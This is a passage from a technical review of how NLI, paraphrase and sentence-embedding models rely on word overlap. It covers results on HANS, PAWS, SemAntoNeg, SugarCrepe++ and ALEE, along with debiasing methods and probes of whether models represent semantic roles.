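| Ordinary | 84.2 | 98.5 | 29.3 |
| 20 passes through the data | 83.4 | 99.0 | 32.6 |
| Forgettable examples | 82.7 | 91.8 | 55.9 |
| Product of experts | 80.0 | 71.6 | 62.2 |

Product of experts gained 33 points on non-entailments but lost 27 on entailments and four on MNLI. It mostly made BERT predict entailment less often. Using forgettable examples gave a much better trade-off.

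Product of experts raised accuracy from 56.9% to 71.6% on WANLI, a set of NLI pairs that the language model GPT-3 wrote and crowd workers filtered. This is stronger evidence for the method because WANLI was not designed around overlap, so the gain looks like a broader improvement. But without separate scores for each label, it could again reflect a greater tendency to reject entailment. WANLI is also an example of language models producing NLI data with fewer simple regularities than MNLI, although Rajaee and colleagues used it only for testing.

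To test whether debiasing works by drawing attention to the rare counterexamples, they also removed all 782 non-entailments with full overlap from the forgettable examples and trained again. Accuracy on HANS non-entailments fell from 55.9% to 50.3%, still far above the original 29.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from other pairs, which fits the idea that the training partly shifts the cutoff.

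In a last experiment, Rajaee and colleagues tested how quickly the shortcut appears. They first had BERT do NLI without fine-tuning, by filling in "yes", "maybe" or "no" between the two sentences. It scored 57.5% on HANS entailments and 53.1% on non-entailments, so pre-training had not strongly biased it towards either answer. After fine-tuning on just 32 MNLI examples per label, the scores were 98.3% and 3.3%. Balancing the examples across levels of word overlap weakened the shortcut but did not prevent it, with scores of 82.2% and 21.5%. The results varied widely between runs, and with so few examples BERT had hardly learned the task.

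### Generative classifiers

All the classifiers so far are discriminative, which means that they estimate the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier estimates the reverse, the probability of the text given each label. It then chooses the label y for which

p(text | y) · p(y)

is highest. Some researchers have argued, mostly from work on images, that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts because they have to account for the whole input and not only for its most convenient feature.

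Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found the opposite in text. They first trained small generative and discriminative networks on artificial data in which a misleading feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The two networks were nearly the same size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) and were trained the same way. The generative one relied more on the misleading feature, and more data did not fully correct this.

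They then had a language model rewrite film reviews in the style of either Shakespeare or young people on the internet, and linked one style to positive reviews and the other to negative reviews in the training data. When the link held for 90% of reviews, BERT and a generative classifier built on GPT-2 both had about 90% accuracy overall. For the worst combination of style and sentiment, accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for the GPT-2 classifier.

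Kasa and colleagues' explanation is that a generative classifier has to model everything that goes with a label, including features irrelevant to the task. They did not test sentence pairs, but the same reasoning would apply to word overlap. A model of paraphrases would learn that the second sentence repeats words from the first, and a role swap repeats all of them.

The severity of this weakness depends on how a language model is used as a classifier. Kasa and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to read a text and then predict its label as the next word, which is closer to how people use large language models. On a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, they compared the models' accuracy on the group of comments each classified least accurately. The fully generative GPT-2 scored 32.8%, the version that predicts the label last scored 40.6%, and BERT scored 44.8%. Among medium-sized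 models without pre-training, the version that predicts the label last scored highest, at 52.9%, compared with 43.3% for BERT. These comparisons use a single random seed, so small differences may not be reliable.

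## Do large language models still make the mistake?

Some large language models still make the mistake, and how often depends on the model and the test. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 correctly identified every non-entailment in a sample of HANS's lexical overlap items but misjudged more than a third of the PAWS pairs. Results from 2026 are scarce. There appear to be no published scores for the strongest models of December 2026 that separate role swaps from other pairs.

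### Larger models and longer training

Before chat models became common, researchers had already seen the error shrink in larger fine-tuned models. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned models of different sizes on ordinary data and tested them on pairs with high overlap. They ran each setting six times and reported the median. Their measure, HEUR, is a difference between two accuracies:

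HEUR = accuracy where the overlap rule is right − accuracy where it is wrong.

A model scores 100 if it always follows the rule and 0 if it is equally accurate on both groups. The table gives results for the lexical overlap items in HANS after one and six passes through MNLI.

| Model | Passes | MNLI (%) | Rule right (%) | Rule wrong (%) | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 |
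| BERT, smaller | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
| BERT, larger | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 |
| BERT, larger | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 4.2 |

After one pass through the training data, the two RoBERTa models differed by only 1.9 points on MNLI but by more than 70 on the misleading items. After six passes, the larger model answered nearly all of this part of HANS correctly.

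A low HEUR score does not always mean that a model compares sentences well, because random guessing also gives a score near 0. With longer training, the smaller BERT gained 40 points on non-entailments but lost 35 on entailments, so its average over the two groups rose only from about 50% to 53%.

Paraphrase identification improved much less. The best model was the larger version of ELECTRA, which was pre-trained to spot words that another model had replaced. After six passes through the Quora questions, it recognized 93.7% of the paraphrases in PAWS-QQP but only 42.0% of the non-paraphrases. Its overall accuracy was 56.6%, while always answering "no" would have scored about 70%. In two of the four comparisons between sizes, the larger model had the worse HEUR score. Exceptions to the overlap rule are about equally rare in MNLI and the Quora data, so their rarity does not explain why size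 helped much more in NLI.

Bandel and colleagues suspected that the advantage of larger models comes from pre-training. A model has to learn the exceptions from very few examples, so they checked whether larger models already handle unusual text better before fine-tuning. They ranked 3,000 new sentences by the probability a group of language models assigned them, then measured each model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts words better. The larger BERT improved on the smaller one by 4% on probable sentences and 15% on improbable ones. For RoBERTa, the improvements were 8% and 33%.

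This evidence is indirect because the experiment did not test whether skill with improbable sentences helps a model reject role swaps. The smaller models also had less room to improve on the probable sentences, where their perplexity was about 2.5 and a perfect score is 1.

### A few examples can bring the shortcut back

Being larger does little to keep a model from making this mistake when it has few examples of the task. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa to do NLI by filling in a blank, much as Rajaee and colleagues did with BERT. This resembles pre-training, so a few examples are enough to teach the task, and one might expect the model to see too little of the dataset to learn its shortcuts.

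With 16 MNLI examples per label, however, the model averaged 98.7% accuracy on HANS items where the shortcuts work and 7.4% where they fail. With SNLI examples, it scored 91.3% and 31.7%. For instance, it labeled "The president advised the doctor" as entailing "The doctor advised the president".

The 48 MNLI examples are very unlikely to have taught the model the overlap rule directly. At the rates in the full training set, 48 pairs would include on average 0.3 with full overlap and 0.03 that contradict the rule. The model probably extended a looser pattern, that entailments tend to share more words than other pairs, and its training sample probably contained no exceptions to correct this. In the study by Bandel and colleagues, a RoBERTa model of the same size rejected 81.4% of the misleading overlap items after one full pass through MNLI.

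### Chat models and their prompts

A chat model needs no fine-tuning on sentence pairs, since a user can describe the task in words. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight such models on items from HANS. They used four prompts: an instruction alone, the instruction with three solved MNLI examples, the instruction with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and the instruction with both. Each cell of the table gives accuracy on the lexical overlap items, first for entailments and then for non-entailments.

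| Model (tested 2024) | Instruction alone (%) | With examples (%) | Step by step (%) | Step by step, with examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 / 100.0 | 96.7 / 99.3 | 94.0 / 100.0 | 95.3 / 100.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3 / 97.7 | 95.3 / 92.9 | 68.0 / 94.6 | 86.1 / 64.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.5 / 83.8 | 93.3 / 38.7 | 75.3 / 77.3 | 85.3 / 75.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9 / 96.2 | 84.4 / 84.7 | 76.5 / 94.7 | 88.3 / 58.6 |
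| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 66.9 / 40.7 | 100.0 / 3.6 | 74.4 / 69.7 | 78.2 / 66.2 |

The models chose among three labels, two of which count as non-entailment, so random guessing would score 33% on entailment pairs and 67% on non-entailment pairs. Mistral's 96.2% on non-entailment pairs with the instruction alone is less impressive than it looks, because the model also rejected nearly half of the real entailments.

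Ordinary MNLI examples made some models follow the overlap rule almost completely, and Llama 2's HEUR score rose from 26 to 96. Yuan and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 examples from the misleading datasets instead. They conclude that this still works less well than giving no examples. On the lexical overlap items, however, it raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.3% on entailments and from 83.8% to 90.3% on non-entailments.

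The source of the examples may also explain why *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result. Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had only pre-training did poorly on HANS without examples but much better with just one, which came from HANS itself. These models also had no training in following instructions, so the example may have helped mainly by showing them what kind of answer to give.

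Step-by-step reasoning often helped, but not on every kind of item. With it, GPT-4's accuracy on non-entailments rose from 80.0% to 94.0% for the constituent rule and fell from 73.5% to 61.3% for the subsequence rule.

Model size also had mixed effects. Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts unless they reason step by step. This seems to contradict Bandel and colleagues, who tested only overlap items, but Yuan and colleagues' Llama 3 results fit both findings. Given the instruction alone, the 70-billion-parameter model rejected more misleading overlap items than the 8-billion-parameter model (96.8% versus 89.2%) but far fewer misleading constituent items (11.1% versus 40.1%).

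Yuan and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and sorted the errors into three types:

- *Distraction*: irrelevant text draws the model away from the sentence that matters. One model dismissed a premise as mere repetition because it began with "red is red" several times.
- *Disguised comprehension*: the model replaces the sentence with a similar one that means something else. It read "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers" as a statement that the doctors believed that the managers introduced the bankers.
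- *Logical fallacy*: the model draws a conclusion that does not follow. From "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor", it inferred that the judge knew the lawyer.

The second type is closest to the overlap error, since the model keeps the words but changes their grammatical relations. But a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of what caused its answer, because it can produce a plausible explanation for an answer it reached another way.

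Their automatic measure of contradictions in the reasoning is even harder to interpret. GPT-4 got all the misleading overlap items right when it reasoned step by step, yet the measure classed only 11.3% of its explanations on these items as free of contradiction. The measure uses an NLI classifier to compare the steps, and it may flag a correct explanation as contradictory because explaining a non-entailment can require describing two incompatible events.

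### When the standard of sameness changes

In the same study, GPT-3.5 scored 74.3% on PAWS, GPT-4 64.2%, the three Llama 2 models between 49.5% and 52.0%, and Gemini-Pro 47.4%. GPT-3.5 also scored higher than GPT-4 on ordinary Quora questions, by 81.2% to 73.7%, so the scores may partly reflect how strictly each model interprets a request to identify duplicates.

In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) found that a model's PAWS score can be a poor guide to its performance on other kinds of pairs. They compared Llama 3 Instruct 8B with XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned on PAWS-Wiki. Their benchmark has ten datasets in three groups: mixed pairs, only non-paraphrases, and only paraphrases. They averaged the error rates within each group, then across the groups. They also asked Llama 3 about the pairs in three ways.

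| Model and question | PAWS-X errors (%) | SNLI non-paraphrases accepted (%) | Definite paraphrases rejected (%) | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, fine-tuned on PAWS | 15.2 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3: are they "paraphrases"? | 44.7 | 7.3 | 9.0 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3: are they "semantically equivalent"? | 40.7 | 1.0 | 34.7 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3: are they "expressing the same content"? | 38.1 | 1.3 | 35.3 | 25.7 |

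The model that did best on PAWS-X accepted almost a third of the SNLI pairs as paraphrases, although these were neutral or contradictory. Training only on pairs with similar wording may have given it too few examples of more obvious differences. Replacing a quarter of the negative training pairs with random mismatches lowered its average error from 27.5% to 26.3%, but replacing three-quarters raised it to 36.8%.

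Llama 3 showed the opposite pattern, doing well on the SNLI pairs but only slightly better on PAWS-X than a model that always answers "no", which would be wrong on 44% of pairs. It also accepted pairs much more readily under one wording of the question than another. Of the English PAWS training pairs, it accepted 79% as "paraphrases" but only 56% as "expressing the same content", while 44% actually have the same meaning.

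A loose standard therefore accounts for some of Llama 3's errors on PAWS, but not all. Even with the strictest wording by this measure, it misclassified 38.1% of the PAWS-X pairs. It also made the opposite mistake, denying with all three questions that "The girl was saddened by the disaster" and "The disaster saddened the girl" mean the same.

Some of the disagreements may come from errors in the labels. PAWS labels a sentence about "568 wz.1902 guns in the Polish inventory" and one about "568 Polish guns" in "the inventory of wz. 1902" as non-paraphrases. Llama 3 treated them as equivalent, perhaps because wz.1902 is the name of a gun and the second sentence is badly phrased. But when Michail and colleagues changed the training labels to "paraphrase" wherever Llama 3 gave that answer to all three questions, XLM-R's average error rose from 27.5% to 34.3%. They take this as a sign that most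 of the original labels are correct.

### High overlap can also help

Overlap can help a model compare two sentences as well as mislead it. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) tested models on NLI pairs containing metaphors, then had another language model rewrite the metaphors in literal terms. They measured overlap by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, so a lower distance means more overlap. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

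| Dataset | Original: edit distance | Original: accuracy (%) | Literal version: edit distance | Literal version: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 6.1 | 95.4 | 24.2 | 88.6 |
| IMPLI | 12.4 | 95.0 | 35.2 | 87.6 |
| FLUTE | 23.6 | 87.5 | 37.2 | 86.7 |
| Fig-QA | 27.3 | 85.2 | 36.3 | 80.6 |
| Meta4XNLI | 101.4 | 90.5 | 108.4 | 88.6 |

Accuracy fell in all five datasets as the sentences became less alike. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that surface features such as overlap and sentence length affect the models' performance more than metaphor does. However, the rewriting also introduced other differences, as some literal versions were longer, some still contained metaphors, and some changed the correct label. Meta4XNLI also doesn't fit the pattern between datasets, because it has the largest edit distance but the third-highest accuracy.

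The results also do not show that Qwen2.5 treated overlap as entailment. In one original pair, the premise was "And they felt it rising, rising", and the hypothesis replaced "it" with "the carpet". The model correctly rejected the entailment. It accepted the entailment only after the premise was reworded to "They experienced the sensation of something increasing in height", which shares far fewer words with the hypothesis. A difference between two sentences may be easier to find when the rest of their wording is nearly identical.

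Edit distance is also a poor measure for role swaps, because swapping two long names can require many character changes even though the sentence keeps the same words.

### Do models represent who did what to whom?

A model needs information about the roles to answer correctly about a role swap. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for that information inside versions of BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B trained only to predict words, without instruction tuning.

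Denning and colleagues' main test used 50 sets of sentences such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Each set had 12 grammatical structures, and each structure appeared with the man as giver and with the woman as giver. They trained a linear classifier on the models' internal vectors to decide whether two sentences had the same roles or reversed ones. They used ten structures for training and the other two for testing, so the classifier could not succeed by memorizing particular constructions.

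Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for chance. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 63%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures were held out. When people rated how similar the sentences were, about 70% rated the pair with the same roles as more similar.

The classifier did better with the attention weights of one attention head in BERT than with the vectors, reaching 79%. In most of the structures, the verb attended more to the person who acted than to the person acted upon. Denning and colleagues did not run this test on the other three models, because words in those models cannot attend to later words.

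Earlier researchers recovered roles from BERT's vectors with more than 90% accuracy. Denning and colleagues point out that ordinary text often makes roles easy to guess, since a boy is more likely to kick a ball than a ball is to kick a boy. In their own sentences, either person could plausibly be the giver.

Their classifier may also have missed some information about roles. Suppose a model stores 1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman gives. Subtracting one sentence's number from the other's gives 0 if the roles are the same and either 2 or −2 if they are reversed. If the data include both 2 and −2, no single cutoff separates them from 0. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors could hold role information in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

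Changing a model's attention heads gives more direct evidence of what they do. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) examines Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google model, and identifies heads that help link a word to a distant position in the sentence. In "the milk that the man gave", for example, "milk" is the object of "gave". Multiplying these heads' output by 1.5 raised accuracy on HANS only from 52.3% to 54.9%, which is still close to chance.

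### Measurements from 2026

Researchers still use the old diagnostic sets. *SkillPoison* (2026), a study of attacks on AI systems, includes HANS and PAWS-Wiki among its three benchmarks.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) compares two models with crowd workers on 529 pairs of reviews. Each pair has an original and a version minimally edited to change the opinion of the food or service. The models and workers judged whether the opinion on each aspect was the same in both. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority of workers on 92% of pairs, about as often as an individual worker did. Qwen3-32B agreed on only 77% to 84%, mostly because it reported changes that the workers did not see. That is the reverse of the overlap error, although the task covers only one part of a review's meaning.

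*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) suggests that models can still overlook edits in programming tasks. When Ismailov and Asanova made small changes to coding prompts, six leading models often ignored changes that altered the meaning. But the models' code also passed the original tests in 85% of cases when 90% of the prompt was removed. The models may therefore have recognized familiar problems and reproduced known solutions, which is a different failure from judging two sentences equivalent.

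### Why high scores are hard to interpret

Another concern with HANS and PAWS, both public since 2019, is that a model's training data may have included the test pairs, their labels or discussions of them. Developers also convert public labelled datasets into instructions and answers for tuning chat models, and PAWS contains tens of thousands of labelled pairs.

Madaan and colleagues checked the pre-training data of two of their own models for contamination. They looked for sequences of eight tokens that also occurred in the test items, then compared accuracy on the full test with accuracy on the items without such matches. They found almost no matches for HANS and no sign that contamination had raised the scores. This result applies only to their own training data. An eight-token search can also miss short HANS sentences if the two halves of a pair appear in a different format.

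Training on similar examples can improve a model's test score even if the model has never seen the exact test items. BERT learned to reject every subject-object swap in HANS after training on 405 swapped sentences from another source. A chat model could likewise learn this pattern and still fail on constructions missing from its training examples.

A test would therefore need new sentences that its makers keep private, and more than one grammatical form for each meaning. For example, "The nurse thanked the pilot" could be paired with three other sentences. The last two columns show the answers of a model that uses only shared content words and of one that uses only noun order.

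| Second sentence | Same meaning? | Answer from shared words | Answer from noun order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot was thanked by the nurse. | yes | yes | no |
| The pilot thanked the nurse. | no | yes | no |
| The nurse was thanked by the pilot. | no | yes | yes |

Only a model that uses the grammar gets all three right. A model that rejects any change in noun order would get full marks on a test with just the second sentence.

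Test makers can also measure how well a model could score using word overlap alone. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an NLI test about Southeast Asian cultures, tried a rule that assigned the three labels by overlap. The rule had an F1 score of 57.0% on the unfiltered pairs and 39.7% on the hard set that remained after filtering. A low score means that it is harder to do well by counting shared words, but it does not guarantee that the test includes role swaps.

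Reporting results separately for each kind of wording change would also help. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, argues that a single yes-or-no label hides which changes preserve meaning, and proposes classifying paraphrases by type. Labeling also requires care, since even the two annotators in PARAPHRASUS, one of them a researcher in semantics, initially disagreed on 56 of 338 closely related pairs.

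The test would also have to be large. If a model wrongly accepts 1% of role swaps, it has a 37% chance of making no errors on a test with 100 swaps (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 1,000 swaps, it would make ten errors on average.

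## Why do sentence embeddings still rate opposite sentences as similar?

A bi-encoder turns each sentence into a vector without any information about the other, whereas a cross-encoder or a chat model receives both sentences together. In tests from 2026, good embedding models still often placed a sentence closer to its opposite than to a paraphrase. Part of this error comes from how the models store and compare meaning, and part may come from how researchers choose the test pairs.

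### One vector for each sentence

Many bi-encoders use mean pooling, which averages the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence. If the sentence has T tokens with vectors h₁, …, h_T, its embedding is

e = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ.

If every word had a fixed vector of length 1, at right angles to every other word's vector, the cosine of two sentence embeddings would equal the cosine of their word counts. The hardware and software questions would score 0.89 and the two flight queries would score 1, so only context can distinguish sentences that use the same words in swapped roles.

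Averaging can also remove what context adds. Suppose that self-attention adds a vector o to the origin of a journey and a vector d to its destination. One flight query then contains "New York" + o and "Florida" + d, and the other contains "Florida" + o and "New York" + d. In both queries, the two places add up to

New York + Florida + o + d.

The two queries have identical averaged embeddings, although each place name has a different vector in each query. A cross-encoder can compare "Florida" in one query with "Florida" in the other before any averaging. A bi-encoder needs a feature for the combination of place and role, such as one that is active only when Florida is the destination. Its feed-forward layers can compute such features, but the model has to store every combination that a later comparison might need. Other embedding models use the last token's vector instead of an average, and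 that single vector has to hold the same information.

The cosine causes a further problem, because one number has to reflect a sentence's topic, its wording and what it claims. Imagine an embedding with a separate part for each, of sizes t, w and p. A reversal keeps the topic and wording but flips the sign of the claim. A paraphrase in new words keeps the topic and claim but has a wording part at right angles to the original one. Their cosines with the original sentence are

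reversal: (t² + w² − p²) / (t² + w² + p²)

paraphrase: (t² + p²) / (t² + w² + p²).

The paraphrase scores higher only if 2p² > w². With t = 3, w = 2 and p = 1, the reversal scores 12/14 ≈ 0.86 and the paraphrase scores 10/14 ≈ 0.71. A classifier that used only the claim would classify both pairs correctly, so the embedding contains the information needed to tell them apart, even though cosine similarity ranks them in the wrong order.

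Research on single words suggests that language models can encode opposite meanings even when similarity scores don't reflect them. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that in Pythia, a family of open language models, similarity scores stop separating synonyms from antonyms after the first layer. Simple classifiers could still recognize antonyms from the internal vectors of small models, and did so almost perfectly with Llama's.

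*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared neuron activity for one word used in two senses, such as "bank", with activity for two synonyms. In nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activity was more similar when the word form was the same than when the meaning was the same. In two of the smaller models, removing 20 dimensions linked to word form, at most 1% of the total, shrank this gap by 37% to 51%, and removing 50 reversed it. The study did not try this on sentence embeddings.

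### Negated opposites

An early test of embedding models on opposites produced some scores far below the 33.3% expected from guessing. Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022) introduced the test, a set of 3,152 multiple-choice items called SemAntoNeg, in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*. For the sentence "I'm guilty", the options are "I'm innocent", "I'm not guilty" and "I'm not innocent", and the model's choice is the one whose embedding is closest to that of the original sentence.

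The ten most downloaded models in a popular library of sentence encoders scored between 1.5% and 83.3% on SemAntoNeg, and five did worse than guessing. A score of 1.5% means the model almost always chose a sentence with the opposite meaning. A large RoBERTa trained on NLI, whose training pairs include many contradictions, scored highest at 93.6%. But training on NLI did not produce a better paraphrase model in general. An NLI-trained BERT scored 87.4% on SemAntoNeg but only 75.9% on MRPC, where the best models exceed 90%.

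The correct choice in SemAntoNeg always shares the fewest words with the original. In the example, its Jaccard index is 0.25, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for the wrong choices. A model that compared only words would therefore score close to zero on the test, as some of these models did. This shows that wording affects their similarity ratings more than meaning does, but it doesn't show whether the embeddings contain the meaning.

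### Triplets with a misleading sentence

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on recent models. Each item has an anchor sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the anchor but means something else. For the anchor "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and the distractor changes "inside" to "outside".

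A model succeeds on a triplet if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If a is the anchor, p the paraphrase, x the distractor and D the set of triplets, the success rate is

SR = (1/|D|) Σ 1[dist(a, p) < min{dist(a, x), dist(p, x)}],

where the bracket counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Random distances would give a rate of one third. Rizwan and colleagues first scaled every embedding to length 1, which makes dist(a, p)² equal to 2 − 2cos(a, p), so ranking by distance is the same as ranking by cosine.

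The experiments covered Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with and without instruction tuning, and two embedding models built on large language models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. The triplets came from CounterFact and SugarCrepe++. CounterFact has prompts about facts, and its distractors ask about a different person or thing. SugarCrepe++ has image captions with several kinds of edit. The table gives examples, with Jaccard indices calculated from the words in each sentence.

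| Collection and change | Example | Overlap of anchor and paraphrase | Overlap of anchor and distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, name replaced | Justin Fleming / Andrew Durante | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| SugarCrepe++, object replaced | clocks on the wall / on the ceiling | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| SugarCrepe++, attribute replaced | open pizza boxes / closed pizza boxes | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| SugarCrepe++, relation replaced | inside a building / outside a building | 0.33 | 0.75 |
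| SugarCrepe++, objects swapped | holds a spoon, looks at a cupcake / the reverse | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The two embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact. On SugarCrepe++, they did best when the caption's main object changed and struggled when only an attribute or a relation changed, including who did what to whom. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that training for similarity rewards a model for relying on the difference that is easiest to detect, which is often a change of name or object.

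Wording may also have made CounterFact easier. In the example, the paraphrase repeats the person's name and so shares more words with the anchor than the distractor does. Word overlap explains the differences within SugarCrepe++ less well, since overlap is almost the same in the replaced-object and replaced-attribute examples.

Rizwan and colleagues also tested embeddings from each layer of a model. With mean pooling, the success rate often dipped around the middle of the network and recovered in the upper layers. Instruction-tuned models matched their untuned versions up to about the middle and improved faster in later layers, but embeddings from their top layers still failed on much of SugarCrepe++.

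The dip in triplet accuracy is hard to explain by wording overpowering meaning alone. The researchers trained linear classifiers to identify each token from its vector, and the classifiers were least accurate in the same middle layers where the triplet errors peaked. The models' scores on several general embedding tasks also dipped there. In those layers, neither the exact words nor the meaning of the sentence is easy to recover.

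The error also occurs without pooling. BERTScore, a common measure of summary quality, matches the token vectors of two texts instead of comparing a single vector for each. Rizwan and colleagues used a language model to write texts that reused a document's words without summarizing it. These texts scored at least as high on BERTScore as the real summary in 64% of cases.

### Comparing sentences across languages

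Word overlap has much less influence when the anchor, the sentence the others are compared with, is in another language. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) took English sentences with existing translations and changed the English in one of four ways. Their software converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, edits the graph and generates a new sentence from it. A model passes an item if it places the translation closer to the original English sentence than to the edited one. Random choice would score 50%.

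The table gives results for six of the 17 models on the part of the test that covers 200 languages. In the last column, a broader term replaces a specific one, such as "bird" for "penguin".

| Model | Negation added (%) | Roles swapped (%) | Antonym (%) | Broader term (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5 large, instruct | 94.5 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 88.9 |
| LaBSE | 89.6 | 90.3 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 88.0 | 82.1 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
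| EmbeddingGemma 300M | 87.1 | 76.5 | 79.8 | 77.5 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | 78.8 | 79.7 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 71.5 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 70.4 |

Negation was the easiest change for the models on average, though not for LaBSE or Nomic. One possible reason is that an added "not" has no counterpart in the translation, and an average of token vectors can preserve that difference. A role swap adds no new word. But antonyms and broader terms also change individual words, and they were about as hard for the models as role swaps, so this can't be the whole explanation.

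The role swap scores probably overstate what the models can do, because some edited sentences differ from the original in more than their roles. For example, one edit turned a sentence about tidal forces between galaxies into one about effects "that the tide looks at". Michail and colleagues count such sentences as valid tests because their meaning changed, but a model could reject them without comparing roles.

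Within the Qwen3 family, the average over all three parts of the test rose with model size, from 69.1% for the smallest model to 80.1% for the largest. LaBSE averaged 87.9% with a small fraction of the parameters. It had been trained to find translations among difficult wrong candidates, which prepared it well for this test.

Accuracy fell by about 16% from single sentences to paragraphs, although only one sentence in each paragraph differed. Mean pooling would produce such a drop, because if an edit changes one of T token vectors by δ and leaves the others alone, the average changes by only δ/T, which shrinks as the text gets longer. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) also reports that negation became harder to detect as sentences got longer.

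### Matching the overlap

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, argues that many tests of this kind confound wording with meaning. People usually reverse a sentence by changing or adding a word or two, but they restate it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's data, natural reversals had a Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original, while full restatements had one of about 0.06. A test that compares reversals with restatements therefore can't show whether a model is insensitive to meaning or only strongly sensitive to wording.

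Frias's solution is a two-by-two design that varies meaning and word overlap separately. The table shows how it would work for the sentence "Doctors should stop the treatment today".

| | Same meaning | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Most words kept (Jaccard 0.71) | Doctors should end the treatment today. | Doctors should continue the treatment today. |
| Most words replaced (Jaccard 0.08) | Physicians ought to end this therapy today. | Physicians ought to continue this therapy today. |

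An unmatched test compares the top right cell with the bottom left one, while a matched test compares the two cells in the same row, where overlap can't favor either answer.

Frias tested nine encoder configurations on two tasks. The first was to judge whether two hypotheses were the same, and the second was to judge whether a rewritten instruction kept a constraint. Frias measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings. AUROC is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing.

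| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Unmatched, all nine configurations | 0.00–0.04 |
| Matched, both levels of overlap, all nine configurations | 0.44–0.82 |
| Matched at high overlap, two best configurations | 0.79–0.90 |

When word overlap was not matched, 13 of the 18 results were exactly zero, meaning that every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase in those cases. When overlap was matched, the two best encoders, BGE and mxbai, usually ranked paraphrases above reversals, while some others stayed near chance. The embeddings of at least some models therefore do distinguish reversals from paraphrases, but the unmatched comparison had hidden this.

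Cosine similarity is still unreliable in practice because word overlap varies from pair to pair. The best cutoffs for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. A system that applies one cutoff to every pair will therefore accept some reversals or reject some restatements. Frias found a deployed similarity check that approved instructions whose meaning had changed.

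The study is small, with ten pairs per task in each cell, and the 95% interval for the best result, 0.90, runs from 0.73 to 1.00. Frias is the only author, one language model generated the pairs, and a single annotator labeled them. The sentences are mostly short instructions about software or medicine. The nine configurations come from seven models, so they are not nine independent tests.

Few of the other tests give the right and wrong answers equal word overlap with the anchor sentence. In SemAntoNeg, a wrong answer always shares more words with the anchor than the right answer does, and in the SugarCrepe++ examples the distractor does. ALEE avoids most of the problem by using an anchor in another language. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) describes a test set with closely matched overlap. It pairs each of 1,000 sentences with versions that introduce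 a synonym, an antonym, a typing error or a negation, and no pair differs in more than one content word.

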